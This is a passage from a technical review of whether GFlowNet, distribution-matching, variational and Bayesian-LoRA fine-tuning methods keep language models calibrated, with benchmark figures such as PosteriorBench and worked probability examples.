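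The source of the samples mattered more than the theory of a shared optimum suggests. The win rate on summaries was 0.67 when 40% of the prompts in each batch used recent responses, 0.82 at 50%, and 0.80 at 60%. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write prompts that provoke toxic replies from another model. On this task, an earlier GFlowNet that alternated between generating samples and training had a diversity score of 0.65, while the asynchronous versions scored between 0.42 and 0.49. If all of them had the same target, most must have failed to reach it. With a larger Llama model, the asynchronous versions produced slightly more diverse prompts than the earlier method.

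With the larger Qwen2.5-32B model, FlowRL also outperformed reward-maximising methods, averaging 48.4% on the math benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. A language model rated the diversity of the solutions and gave FlowRL nearly twice the score of PPO, the most diverse baseline. Trajectory balance allows training on samples from older versions of a model, but FlowRL needed a correction for them. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

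FlowRL's target is very sharp. Its setting is equivalent to $\beta = 1/15$, and its rescaled rewards for right and wrong responses differ by 2 when half the responses in a group are right. The target then multiplies the odds of a right response over a wrong one by $e^{30}$, or about $10^{13}$. FlowRL also divides log probabilities by response length, because responses of up to 8,000 tokens otherwise made training unstable. If every response has $L$ tokens, this has the same effect on the target as dividing $\beta$ by $L$, which makes the target even sharper.

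The result is close to the filtered model described earlier. A model that reaches this target may keep many ways of solving a problem while putting almost all its probability on one final answer. This is harmless when the model reliably favors the correct answer. But when it can't distinguish which of two answers is right, it will become almost certain of the more common one, according to the earlier calculation. FlowRL's accuracy and diversity results do not test this prediction.

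### Does the learned partition function matter?

A GFlowNet is supposed to use $Z$, the partition function, to measure how far each probability is from the target. When Liu and colleagues replaced FlowRL's learned $\log Z$ with random numbers, average accuracy rose slightly, from 35.6% to 36.2%. They conclude that the learned value contributed almost nothing. The learned value also made training less stable, with extremely large gradients in 55 of 421 steps.

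FlowRL may still move in the right direction despite this. When a model trains on its own samples, adding the same number to the residual of every response to a prompt leaves the average gradient unchanged, apart from the effect of dividing by length. An inaccurate $Z$ therefore mainly adds noise. But the result suggests that FlowRL's higher accuracy did not depend on a correctly normalised target. In a synthetic test with a three-peaked target, FlowRL's samples were still nearly uniform after 500 steps, and replacing $\log Z$ with random numbers made little difference.

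GFlowRL instead estimates $\log Z$ from the batch and limits the effect of extreme residuals. It was more accurate than FlowRL on the math benchmarks, and its diversity score was 3.93 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for FlowRL and 1.21 for GRPO. It also trained successfully on Qwen3 models with 30 and 235 billion parameters, on which FlowRL did not converge, but its advantage over GRPO was smaller on these models, at 2.5 and 1.0 percentage points. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss has the intended target if it does not divide by length and no residual is limited, but they say this does not guarantee that training will reach that target.

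Kim and colleagues use the learned $Z$ to estimate the model's current accuracy on a question, which they show is approximately $\beta \log Z$ when the target starts from the most recent version of the model instead of the original one. PACED-RL uses this estimate to select questions that the model gets right about half the time. The estimate is a kind of confidence, since it predicts from the question alone whether the model will be right. Their discussion of calibration concerns the accuracy of this estimate, not the model's confidence in the answers it gives.

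The estimate works because each update falls far short of its stated target. The exact relation includes $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the model before and after the update, but Kim and colleagues leave this term out because its average stayed below 0.004. With their $\beta$ of 0.05, the term would be about 0.465 if a model that is right half the time reached the target in one update. Training therefore takes many small steps towards a target that changes with each update, and that target does not tie the model to the original base model's probabilities.

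Kim and colleagues' results also make FlowRL's advantage less certain. FlowRL averaged slightly less than GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (36.5% versus 37.2%) and also trailed it on the 1.5-billion-parameter version (27.1% versus 29.1%). Kim and colleagues used different training data and limited responses to 3,072 tokens, so their results do not directly contradict those of Zhu and colleagues. PACED-RL did better than both methods, but so did LILO, which also selects questions of medium difficulty. With the 7-billion-parameter model, LILO matched PACED-RL's 40.1%, although it had to generate four times as many responses. Choosing better questions may therefore explain much of PACED-RL's improvement.

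### The missing calibration comparison

The most useful evidence would compare the ECE, Brier score or log loss of a GFlowNet-tuned model and an RLHF-tuned model from the same base. The main results of Hu and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues and the FlowRL, GFlowRL and PACED-RL papers instead measure accuracy, win rates, diversity or training speed, so they cannot show which approach preserves calibration better.

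Diversity is a poor substitute for a direct measure of calibration. Suppose one model always gives the same answer to a given question and is right on half the questions. Its semantic confidence is 1 and its accuracy is 0.5, so it is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.5. For every question, a second model gives the right answer in half its samples and spreads the rest over many wrong answers. Its most common answer is always right, but its confidence is only 0.5, so it is underconfident, also with an ECE of 0.5. Kim and colleagues use pass@k, the share of questions with at least one right answer among $k$ samples, as a proxy for diversity. The second model does much better on pass@k, even though both models are right in half their samples and have the same ECE.

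The diversity scores for FlowRL and GFlowRL are even less informative about calibration, because they rate how varied the solutions are, and a model can reach the same wrong answer in many ways. These studies already sampled multiple responses to questions with known answers, so measuring semantic calibration would take little extra work. It would require new samples at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, because the FlowRL evaluations and the PACED-RL pass@k tests used a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, and both settings make answers agree more often.

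## How close do distribution-matching methods get to their target?

A calibrated target helps only if training reaches it. The GFlowNet in the random-number experiment came very close to its target, but the task had only 101 valid outputs. A model that writes sentences has far more possible outputs, and most of them never appear during training. Researchers need to compare the model's outputs with samples from the target to measure how close it gets, but they rarely have such samples. The lack of samples also makes training difficult, and researchers have proposed several ways around it besides GFlowNets.

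### Training without target samples

If a developer has samples from the target, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on them minimises the forward KL. Distributional policy gradients (DPG), the algorithms that Korbak and colleagues study, minimise the same divergence using samples from the model in training. To correct for the difference, they weight each text $x$ by its target score divided by the model's probability. Each training step follows the average of

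$$\frac{P(x)}{\pi(x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(x),$$

where $\nabla\log\pi(x)$ is the change in the model's parameters that raises the probability of $x$ fastest.

The three answers have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, so their weights are 7.5, 20 and 20. The average weight over the model's samples is 10, which is $Z$, the sum of the scores. Korbak and colleagues subtract $Z$ from every weight, which makes the training steps less noisy without changing their average. The most common answer's weight becomes −2.5, so it becomes less likely, while the other two weights become 10, so those answers become more likely. Once the model matches the target, every weight is zero after this subtraction.

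The weights are very large for texts that are common under the target but rare under the model. An answer with a score of 3 and a model probability of 0.001 has a weight of 3,000 but appears only once in a thousand samples. Most batches don't include it, and a batch that does changes the model sharply. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) introduced generation with distributional control (GDC), which uses the same kind of weights but samples from a saved copy of the model. GDC replaces the copy only when the current model has a lower estimated forward KL.

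*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) extends DPG to a family of divergences. Its method, f-DPG, can minimise KL divergence in either direction, or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. If $\rho$ is the target probability of a text divided by its model probability, the forward-KL weight is $\rho - 1$ after the subtraction, and the Jensen–Shannon weight is $\log(1+\rho) - \log 2$. For the rare answer above, $\rho$ is 300, so the weights are 299 and about 5. Jensen–Shannon divergence therefore prevents one rare text from dominating a batch, but it also raises that text's probability less. Go and colleagues found no divergence that was best in every case, though Jensen–Shannon often did much better than forward KL.

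*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) presents contrastive twist learning (CTL), which leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network to reweight its next-token probabilities. If the target is texts with a certain property, the ideal weight, or "twist", for a token is the probability that the original model will produce such a text after writing that token. Suppose the target contains only stories that mention a goblin, and the original model gives "sea" a probability of 0.9 as the next word and "magic" 0.1. If 0.1% of the stories that continue with "sea" mention a goblin, and 5% of those that continue with "magic" do, the target probabilities are 0.15 for "sea" and 0.85 for "magic".

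CTL learns the twists by comparing partial texts from the target with partial texts from the reweighted model. It raises the twist for partial texts that are more common under the target and lowers it for those more common under the reweighted model. If exact target samples are unavailable, CTL uses weighted samples instead. Zhao and colleagues minimise forward KL at every text length, hoping to keep early mistakes from ruling out partial texts that could still end well.

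### A benchmark with exact target samples

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) created a test for which they did have target samples. They wanted efficient ways to study behaviours that a language model rarely shows. Their target is the original model's distribution restricted to responses that show a given behaviour, with the relative probabilities of those responses unchanged. Dymetman's filtered model has the same form, but it keeps correct answers instead.

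Xun and colleagues took 20 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and generated 50 million responses to each with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. They used simple text searches to label the billion responses for seven behaviours, including swearing, mentioning goblins, using an em dash and repeating a word three times in a row. They then chose 21 pairs of prompt and behaviour as tasks, in which the behaviour's probability ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. For each task, they set aside 250 responses with the behaviour to represent the target.

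Each method had to produce a sampler that showed the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses and used at most twice as much computation per response as the original model. Xun and colleagues then compared the sampler's responses that showed the behaviour with the target, using both forward and reverse KL divergence. They capped each response's contribution to the forward KL at 50 so that a single missed response could not determine the score. They also counted the inferences needed to build each sampler, with every generated response, probability calculation and gradient computation counting as one.

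The baseline was SFT on the original model's responses that showed the behaviour. This is a form of distribution matching that uses samples from the target instead of ordinary instruction data. The table shows average results at about 500,000 inferences.

| Method | Failed runs (of 63) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Median share of responses with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 10.0 | 17.2 | 24% |
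| GFlowNet | 10 | 13.5 | 20.5 | 91% |
| CTL | 6 | 18.6 | 19.2 | 44% |
| GDC | 2 | 22.7 | 26.8 | 29% |
| DPG with forward KL | 19 | 36.4 | 68.1 | 21% |

These divergences are large. A forward KL of 10 means that a typical response from the target is about 22,000 times less likely under the sampler. At small budgets, SFT and the older training methods mostly failed to reach the 10% threshold. At larger budgets, almost every older method had a higher KL than SFT in both directions for the same budget. The only exception was GFlowNet's reverse KL at its largest budget, which was lower than SFT's by less than one standard error.

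GFlowNet's average depends heavily on its failed runs. Each failed run received a forward KL of 50, the score of a sampler that always repeats one response. Without its 10 failed runs, GFlowNet's average forward KL would be about 6.6, though comparing this with SFT's 10.0 isn't fair because SFT's average includes the hardest tasks. Excluding failed runs gives averages of about 22 for GDC and 31 for DPG, so those methods were far from the target even when they passed.

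The Jensen–Shannon version of DPG did not show the advantage that Go and colleagues had reported, but Xun and colleagues did not tune it separately. On 12 of the tasks, its forward KL was 35.6 and its reverse KL was 75.1, compared with 35.1 and 66.2 for the forward-KL version.

The results for individual tasks below show where the methods differ. Each pair of numbers gives the forward KL, then the reverse KL, from one run at the method's largest budget.

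| Behaviour and its probability | SFT | GFlowNet | CTL | GDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash, 0.025 | 0.4 / 0.3 | 2.0 / 1.4 | 2.2 / 1.9 | 2.1 / 2.7 |
| Goblin, 0.00011 | 2.3 / 3.0 | 7.8 / 4.2 | 8.5 / 7.8 | 28.9 / 29.1 |
| Swearing, 0.000056 | 3.1 / 4.3 | 9.1 / 2.8 | 20.3 / 12.1 | 49.7 / 56.2 |
| ChatGPT, 0.000051 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 4.8 / 1.6 | 23.7 / 3.9 | 38.0 / 36.5 |
| Swearing, 0.000018 | 6.7 / 6.6 | 7.8 / 2.7 | 11.0 / 7.0 | 49.8 / 59.6 |

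On the three rarest of these tasks, GFlowNet had a lower reverse KL than SFT but a higher forward KL. Its responses were plausible under the target, but it missed more of the target's responses than SFT did. This usually happens when a method minimises reverse KL, as trajectory balance does when it trains on a model's own samples. If the missing responses contained different answers, GFlowNet would also be overconfident in the answers it kept.

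More training did not always bring a method closer to its target, and a version of a model with a high average reward can be much further from the target than an earlier version. Hu, Jain and colleagues' original GFlowNet recipe keeps the saved version with the highest average log reward, which gave a forward KL of 25.5 and a reverse KL of 58.1 on the same 12 tasks. Xun and colleagues instead ranked the saved versions mainly by estimated reverse KL, which reduced the figures to 10.9 and 14.1.

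### Why training fails on rare behaviours

The older methods learn from examples of the behaviour that they happen to generate during training. At about 500,000 inferences, all their failed runs were on tasks where the behaviour's probability was below 1%, and most were on tasks where it was below 1 in 10,000. The rarest behaviour was mentioning ChatGPT while writing about a wrestling match, which the model did in about one response in 100,000. A run of 400,000 responses would therefore include about four examples.

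SFT keeps the examples of the behaviour and trains on them many times. DPG skips every update until it finds an example, which it uses once and discards. GDC gives zero weight to responses without the behaviour, and a CTL update with no examples contains no information about the behaviour. GFlowNet stores and reuses its highest-reward responses, which may be one reason it did better than DPG and GDC.

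Lowering the required share of responses with the behaviour from 10% to 1% allowed few of the failed runs to pass, except for DPG with forward KL. Most of the samplers that still failed never showed the behaviour in 1,024 responses. With the lower threshold, SFT could use earlier versions of its model, and its average forward KL fell to 4.6 and its average reverse KL to 7.4.

SFT did more than memorise its examples. At budgets of about one to four million inferences, it had a lower KL in both directions on every task than a sampler that repeated its training responses. But it needed many inferences, because finding each example took an average of $1/p$ responses from the original model, where $p$ is the behaviour's probability. Writing a system prompt that asked for the behaviour took far fewer. Prompt-based methods stopped improving after about 100,000 inferences, but SFT needed about a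 million to match them.

### The case for the older methods

PosteriorBench gives each method only a yes-or-no label for every response. Hu, Jain and colleagues designed their GFlowNet for graded rewards such as a sentence's likelihood, and Zhao and colleagues used graded signals such as a classifier's probability that a text has the desired property. A graded reward can guide training before the model has produced any complete success. Xun and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that most unwanted behaviours are either present or absent, and that someone would have to design a good graded signal for each one. Because its labels are yes-or-no, the benchmark resembles reinforcement learning on hard problems, where a checker marks each answer right or wrong, more than it resembles RLHF, where a reward model scores every response.

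SFT also depends on a supply of target samples. Rejection sampling provides them in PosteriorBench because no behaviour is rarer than 1 in 100,000. If a behaviour occurred in 1 in a billion responses, even four million responses would probably contain no examples. For a graded target, exact rejection sampling also requires an upper limit on the ratio between the target and the distribution that supplies the samples, and Zhao and colleagues note that this limit is often unknown. According to Xun and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on exact target samples matched or beat CTL, but judged it less efficient in their graded setting.

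CTL was also at a disadvantage because PosteriorBench tested it without sequential Monte Carlo, the method its twists were designed for. Sequential Monte Carlo generates many texts in parallel and repeatedly copies the promising ones and drops the others, which can compensate for imperfect twists. PosteriorBench used the reweighted model alone because it required every sampler to be able to calculate the probability of any response.

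The tests of trained samplers were also small. Responses in the main benchmark had at most 50 tokens, and Xun and colleagues tried larger models only with methods that needed no training. They also tested Qwen3.5-0.8B on two behaviours that a language model had to judge, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse on these behaviours, partly because KL adds up over a longer text. SFT reached the 10% threshold only after overfitting its training responses.

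Two other omissions matter more for calibration. PosteriorBench trains a separate sampler for every prompt, so a model never has to give the same probabilities to questions it cannot tell apart. That constraint caused the overconfidence in the earlier look-alike example. PosteriorBench also includes no PPO or DPO baseline, so it cannot show whether distribution matching gets closer to a target than RLHF does.

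A model can also match its target closely and still get facts wrong, because a target such as the distribution of responses with an em dash contains whatever errors the original model makes. If the target is calibrated, a low KL is still valuable because it limits how far any answer's probability can be from the target's. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the difference is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This bound guarantees that every answer is within 0.1 of its target probability only if the KL is 0.02 or less. The lowest KL in the table above is 0.3, which would allow a difference of up to 0.39. The actual difference could be much smaller, since most of the divergence may come from wording.

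Xun and colleagues compared one kind of probability with observed frequency. They used each sampler to estimate how often the original model showed the behaviour, correcting for the difference between the sampler's probabilities and the original model's. The best training method, SFT at its largest budget, gave estimates that were off by a factor of about four on average. Samplers with a lower KL gave better estimates. Those that needed more responses than they were given mostly underestimated the behaviour's probability.

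### What a small training loss guarantees

Without target samples, a developer usually has only the training loss to go by. Real training never brings a GFlowNet's balance loss all the way to zero. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove what a small loss implies. For trajectory balance on texts, their result is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi) \le c\,\sqrt{K\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\bigl[\Delta(x)^2\bigr]}.$$

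Here $\Delta(x)$ is the residual in the trajectory balance loss, and $\mu$ is the distribution of the training samples. The number $c$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the target's, which is at most 2. The coverage factor $K$ is the largest value of $|\pi(x)-p(x)|/(c\,\mu(x))$, so it is large when the model's errors fall on texts that are rare in training.

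For the three answers with target probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and model probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the two KL divergences add up to 0.20. If the model trains on its own samples and $Z$ is correct, the average squared residual is 0.16, $c$ is 0.4 and $K$ is 2.5. The theorem gives an upper limit of 0.25, which is close to the actual sum.

With poor coverage, a tiny loss guarantees almost nothing about how close the model is to its target. Suppose two answers each have a reward of 1, so the target gives each a probability of 0.5, but the model gives answer B a probability of one in a million. If the learned $Z$ is 1 instead of 2, the residual for answer A is almost zero. The residual for B is −13.8, but B almost never appears in training, so the average squared residual is only 0.0002. $K$ is 500,000, the upper limit on the combined KL is 9.8, and its true value is 6.9. Despite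 the tiny loss, the model is almost certain of answer A, which should have a probability of 0.5. If A and B appeared equally often in training, the average squared residual for the same model would be about 95.

The same problem helps explain why GFlowNet failed on rare behaviours in PosteriorBench. Xun and colleagues set the reward to the original model's probability for a response with the behaviour, and to one hundred-millionth of that probability for any other response. They used subtrajectory balance, a loss that Hu, Chen and colleagues' theorem also covers. Responses without the behaviour already have the right probabilities relative to one another, so the original model's loss on them is zero. The loss stays at zero until the model generates an example of the behaviour, even though the model is far from the target.

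Hu, Chen and colleagues also show that, under their conditions, the combined KL falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ training steps, so halving it takes about four times as many steps. However, it falls only to a floor set by imbalances that small changes in the network's parameters cannot correct. The guarantee requires good coverage throughout training, and if the training samples come from the model being trained, their distribution must not change too quickly. Mixing in samples from a fixed source can help meet both requirements.

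Hu, Chen and colleagues contrast their theorem with an earlier guarantee by Lei and colleagues (2026), which requires every residual to be small. If every residual is between -0.1 and 0.1, no answer's probability can be off by more than 0.18. This limit would be useful for calibration, but nobody can check the residual for every possible text. The new theorem requires only the average residual to be small, but this is the true average over the training distribution, and the theorem also depends on a coverage factor that developers cannot calculate in practice. Hu, Chen and colleagues say researchers still have to verify whether their conditions hold for real neural networks.

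## Do variational methods improve calibration?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley applied variational inference to RLHF, where it approximates a posterior that is hard to sample from. Papers on "variational" fine-tuning usually apply it to something else. Some methods infer hidden text, such as the reasoning between a question and its answer. Others infer a distribution over the model's weights and average the predictions of several sets of weights.

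### The evidence lower bound

Let $y$ be something we observe and $h$ something hidden that helps to explain it. The probability of $y$ is an average over every possible $h$, and there are usually far too many to add up. Variational inference introduces a distribution $q$ that is easy to sample from and uses the inequality

$$\log p(y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim q}\bigl[\log p(y \mid h)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(h)\,\|\,p(h)\bigr).$$

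The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term is larger when $q$ puts more probability on values of $h$ that explain $y$ well. The second is a penalty that grows as $q$ moves away from $p(h)$, the distribution of $h$ before observing $y$. The gap between the two sides is the reverse KL from $q$ to the posterior $p(h \mid y)$, so the bound is exact when $q$ equals the posterior.

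For example, suppose a model reasons carelessly 80% of the time and carefully 20% of the time. Careless reasoning gives the right answer a quarter of the time, and careful reasoning always does. The probability of a right answer is 0.4, and its logarithm is −0.92. If $q$ copies the model's 80/20 split, the bound is −1.11. But careless and careful reasoning are equally common among right answers (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 × 1), so setting $q$ to 50/50 raises the bound to −0.92, the log-probability itself.

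| In the bound | Hidden reasoning | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| $y$ | The right answer to a question | All the labels in the training set |
| $h$ | A chain of reasoning | The adapter's weights |
| $p(h)$ | Chains the model writes without seeing the answer | A prior, usually a bell curve around zero |
| $q(h)$ | Chains from a model that may see the answer | A bell curve with a learned mean and variance for each weight |

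### Inferring hidden reasoning

Developers often have questions with known answers but no worked solutions. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) presents TRICE, a method for training on such data. It maximises the log probability of the known answer, averaged over all the chains of reasoning the model might write.

TRICE alternates between finding reasoning chains that lead to the known answers and training the model on them. It starts by storing one chain for each question, which can be generated using a prompt that reveals the answer. At each step, the model generates a new chain for each question in a batch, without the answer in the prompt. A chain that reaches the right answer replaces the stored one. TRICE then trains the model to make the stored chains more likely, skipping any question that has no successful chain yet. The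 stored chains are approximate samples from the posterior, so TRICE does not need to train a separate $q$. Hu, Jain and colleagues used a GFlowNet to sample from the same kind of posterior.

In theory, this objective favours calibrated answers, because the log probability of the known answer is a proper score. In the earlier example, 100 questions look alike to the model, and the right answer is A for 70 of them and B for 30. Assume the model starts by giving A a probability of 0.7 on every question. A simpler method samples one chain per question and trains only on the chains that reach the right answer. On average, 49 chains for the A questions and 9 for the B questions do so, which means 84% of the training examples lead to A. Once the model has learned that proportion, the next round raises it to 93%, and further rounds bring it close to 100%. TRICE keeps a successful chain for every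 question, including B questions whose latest chain failed, so 70 of its 100 stored chains lead to A and the probability of A stays at 0.7.

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives this difference in a more general form. It shows that training on successful samples and reinforcement learning with binary rewards both favour easier questions, because they weight each question by how often the model already answers it correctly.

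Their own method trains a second model as $q$ and gives it the right answer as a hint. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) explains the appeal of such hints: on hard questions, chains written without the answer rarely succeed, so the model has little to learn from. The training by Zhou and colleagues has two alternating steps:

1. The main model writes several chains without the hint, and $q$ learns to produce the ones that lead to right answers.
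2. With the hint, $q$ writes several chains, and the main model learns from them. A chain gets more weight if it usually leads to a right answer and if the main model could plausibly have written it.

The weights for each question add up to 1, so a hard question counts as much as an easy one, as long as at least one chain succeeds.

The method only approximates the log probability of the right answer. The plausibility weight should be the chain's probability under the main model divided by its probability under $q$. Over thousands of tokens this ratio varies wildly, so Zhou and colleagues replace it with its geometric mean per token. If a chain of 1,000 tokens is $e^{50}$ times less likely under the main model than under $q$, its weight falls by only 5%. The main model can therefore learn from reasoning it would almost never have produced, which weakens the argument for calibration.

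Phan and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both emphasise accuracy. On GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, TRICE was more accurate than earlier methods, including supervised fine-tuning on human-written reasoning. Zhou and colleagues report consistent improvements for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models on math, coding and science tests. It would be particularly interesting to test calibration here, because base models lose their semantic calibration when they use chain-of-thought. These objectives score the answers that the chains lead to, rather than the text of the chains as pretraining does.

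Other recent methods use hidden variables that are not text. *ReGuLaR* (2026) replaces the written chain with a sequence of internal states. *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) uses the bound while the model is answering, alternating between writing a chain and revising a vector that represents the underlying thought. This makes the chain and the vector more consistent, but it offers no obvious protection against overconfidence, since a wrong chain can also fit its vector well.

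### Learning a variance for the weights

Fine-tuning normally ends with a single set of weights, even if many others would fit the data equally well. A Bayesian model averages its predictions over all of them. Suppose two sets of weights give an answer log odds of 1 and 7. The probabilities are 0.73 and 0.999, which average 0.87, whereas the midpoint log odds of 4 would give 0.98. If the two sets gave log odds of 3.9 and 4.1 on another question, the average probability would still be 0.98. Averaging therefore lowers confidence mainly on questions where the sets' predictions differ, while temperature scaling divides the log odds by the same number on every question.

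A distribution over billions of weights would take a lot of memory and compute, so researchers usually restrict it to LoRA adapters, which add the product $BA$ of two small matrices to a pretrained weight matrix. *BLoB* (Wang, Shi et al., 2024) gives each entry of $A$ a learned mean and standard deviation. Each training step samples $A$ by adding random noise, scaled by the standard deviations, to the means. It then adjusts the means, the standard deviations and $B$ to reduce the sum of the log loss and the KL from the prior. The log loss shrinks the standard deviation of any weight whose exact value matters, while the KL term stops the standard deviations from shrinking to zero. To answer a question, the model averages its predictions over random draws of $A$, typically 10.

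Three related methods differ mainly in where they put the randomness:

- IVON-LoRA, which Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, describe, gets the variances from the optimiser. Common optimisers already store a number for each weight that sets its step size, and in IVON this number also determines the weight's variance. The extra training time is about 1%.
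- Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, make both $A$ and $B$ random but generate each from a small random matrix, 9 by 9 in their main tests. A learned transformation allows this matrix to have a more complicated distribution than a bell curve.
- Xiang, Li and Lu (2026), in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, present PoLAR-VBLL, which makes only the last layer random. The large network then runs once per question, however many draws the method averages.

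### Results for variational adapters

All four papers measure token-level calibration after fine-tuning on the training set of each of the same six datasets. Five are multiple-choice: the small and medium versions of WinoGrande (choosing which of two options completes a sentence), the easy and challenge versions of ARC (school science), and OpenBookQA (elementary science). The sixth, BoolQ, has yes-or-no questions.

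The table gives the average ECE. It includes the Laplace approximation, which starts from an ordinary fine-tuned model and uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how far the weights could move without fitting the data much worse. The averages for PoLAR-VBLL leave out WinoGrande-small.

| Method | Model | Ordinary LoRA | Variational method | Laplace after ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVON-LoRA, 10 draws | Llama-2-7B | 0.218 | 0.106 | 0.073 |
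| BLoB, 10 draws | Llama-2-7B | 0.181 | 0.051 | 0.118 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 draws | Llama-2-7B | 0.180 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| PoLAR-VBLL | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.111 | 0.033 | 0.065 |

Every variational method more than halved the average ECE. The largest reduction in the Bayesian-LoRA paper, which Lin and colleagues report as "up to 84%", was from 0.308 to 0.049 on WinoGrande-small. On ARC-Easy, the method lowered ECE only from 0.089 to 0.053. PoLAR-VBLL's ECE ranged from 0.018 on BoolQ to 0.049 on ARC-Challenge.

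Training with noisy weights provides some of the benefit, even without averaging predictions. Cong and colleagues report that IVON, using a single prediction with the mean weights, raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and lowered ECE by 4.6 points, to 0.172. Averaging predictions over 10 draws of the weights lowered ECE to 0.106 but reduced the accuracy gain to 1.7 points. BLoB's average ECE was 0.121 with the mean weights and 0.051 with averaged predictions.

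Variational methods have a much smaller advantage over simpler fixes. In tests by Lin and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the average ECE of ordinary LoRA to 0.064, and the Laplace approximation did slightly better than Bayesian-LoRA. Laplace looks worse in the BLoB paper largely because of an ECE of 0.333 on ARC-Easy. On that dataset, it had an ECE of 0.054 in the IVON paper and 0.034 in the Bayesian-LoRA paper, so the high value probably comes from a poor training setup.

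Lin and colleagues also used label smoothing, which trains a model to give the labelled answer a probability below 1 and so reduces confidence on its own. Their BLoB figures are identical to those Wang and colleagues published, which suggests that they did not retrain BLoB with label smoothing. The methods also rank differently by log loss than by ECE. On WinoGrande-small, Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest ECE, but its log loss was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for temperature scaling and 0.63 for BLoB. Assigning each of the two options a probability of 0.5 would give a log loss of 0.69.

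Bayesian-LoRA had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar subjects. After training on OpenBookQA, ordinary LoRA had an ECE between 0.34 and 0.39 on computer science, engineering, law and health questions from MMLU. Bayesian-LoRA's ECE was between 0.11 and 0.21, and it beat temperature scaling on every subject except engineering. Lin and colleagues think temperature scaling's fixed adjustment becomes outdated when the questions change.

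### Why the learned variance may be too small

Maximising the ELBO minimises reverse KL, which can make $q$ too narrow. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If $q$ treats the weights as independent, the best fit under reverse KL gives each a variance of only 0.19, because independent draws with a larger variance would often land on combinations that are unlikely under the posterior. Forward KL would keep the variance at 1. IVON-LoRA and BLoB treat the random entries of the adapter as independent. If their draws are too similar, the predictions will agree too often and the averaged prediction will remain overconfident.

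Two results fit this explanation but don't prove it. In the Bayesian-LoRA paper, a more flexible $q$ lowered ECE on OpenBookQA from 0.058 to 0.049. Xiang and colleagues found that replacing PoLAR-VBLL's learned variance with a Laplace estimate lowered ECE on all six datasets, including from 0.088 to 0.038 on WinoGrande-medium. The table above includes this step; without it, PoLAR-VBLL's average ECE would be 0.049. Xiang and colleagues say that even without this step, the variational training was better calibrated than a last-layer Laplace approximation on every dataset, but their figures show it was slightly worse on WinoGrande-medium and BoolQ.

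### A baseline that overfits

The ordinary LoRA models in these comparisons were badly overfitted. On WinoGrande-small, Cong and colleagues' baseline was right 66.5% of the time but had a log loss of 4.19, six times what it would have had by assigning 50% to each answer. More training data on the same task improved calibration, with an ECE of 0.253 on WinoGrande-medium compared with 0.328 on WinoGrande-small. Wang and colleagues attribute their baseline's low ECE on BoolQ, 0.032, to the size of that dataset. Cong and colleagues suggest that IVON helps by preventing overfitting, and note that fine-tuning on larger instruction datasets is less prone to overfitting and poor calibration. When Lin and colleagues trained on WikiText-2, a collection of ordinary text, standard LoRA had a test ECE of only about 0.015, which left little room for improvement, and Bayesian-LoRA had one of about 0.014.

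The main comparisons in the four papers include neither the original pretrained model nor an RLHF-trained one, so a variational adapter with an ECE of 0.05 might be better or worse calibrated than the model it started from. Lin and colleagues did fine-tune two instruction-tuned Qwen models on competition math. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, their method lowered chain-of-thought ECE from 0.122 to 0.058 for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 0.090 to 0.063 for the 30-billion-parameter one. The test does not show how the original instruct models compared. Lin and colleagues leave applying their method to instruction tuning and RLHF for future work.

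Averaging over weights would probably help less with the miscalibration caused by RLHF. Averaging lowers confidence where the data leave the weights uncertain, but a reward can make all plausible weights overconfident in the same answer. In the earlier RLHF example, answer A is right only 70% of the time but gets a probability of 0.945. If every draw of the weights gives A that probability, the average is also 0.945.

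## Does supervised fine-tuning preserve calibration?

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced badly overconfident models in the adapter experiments above. Yet SFT came closest to the target in PosteriorBench, and the SFT version of Mistral-7B was better calibrated than the version that was also trained with DPO. All these SFT models minimised the same log loss, so the loss alone cannot explain such different results.

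### SFT as distribution matching

Suppose the responses to a prompt come from a distribution $p$, and $\pi$ is the model in training. The average log loss splits into two parts:

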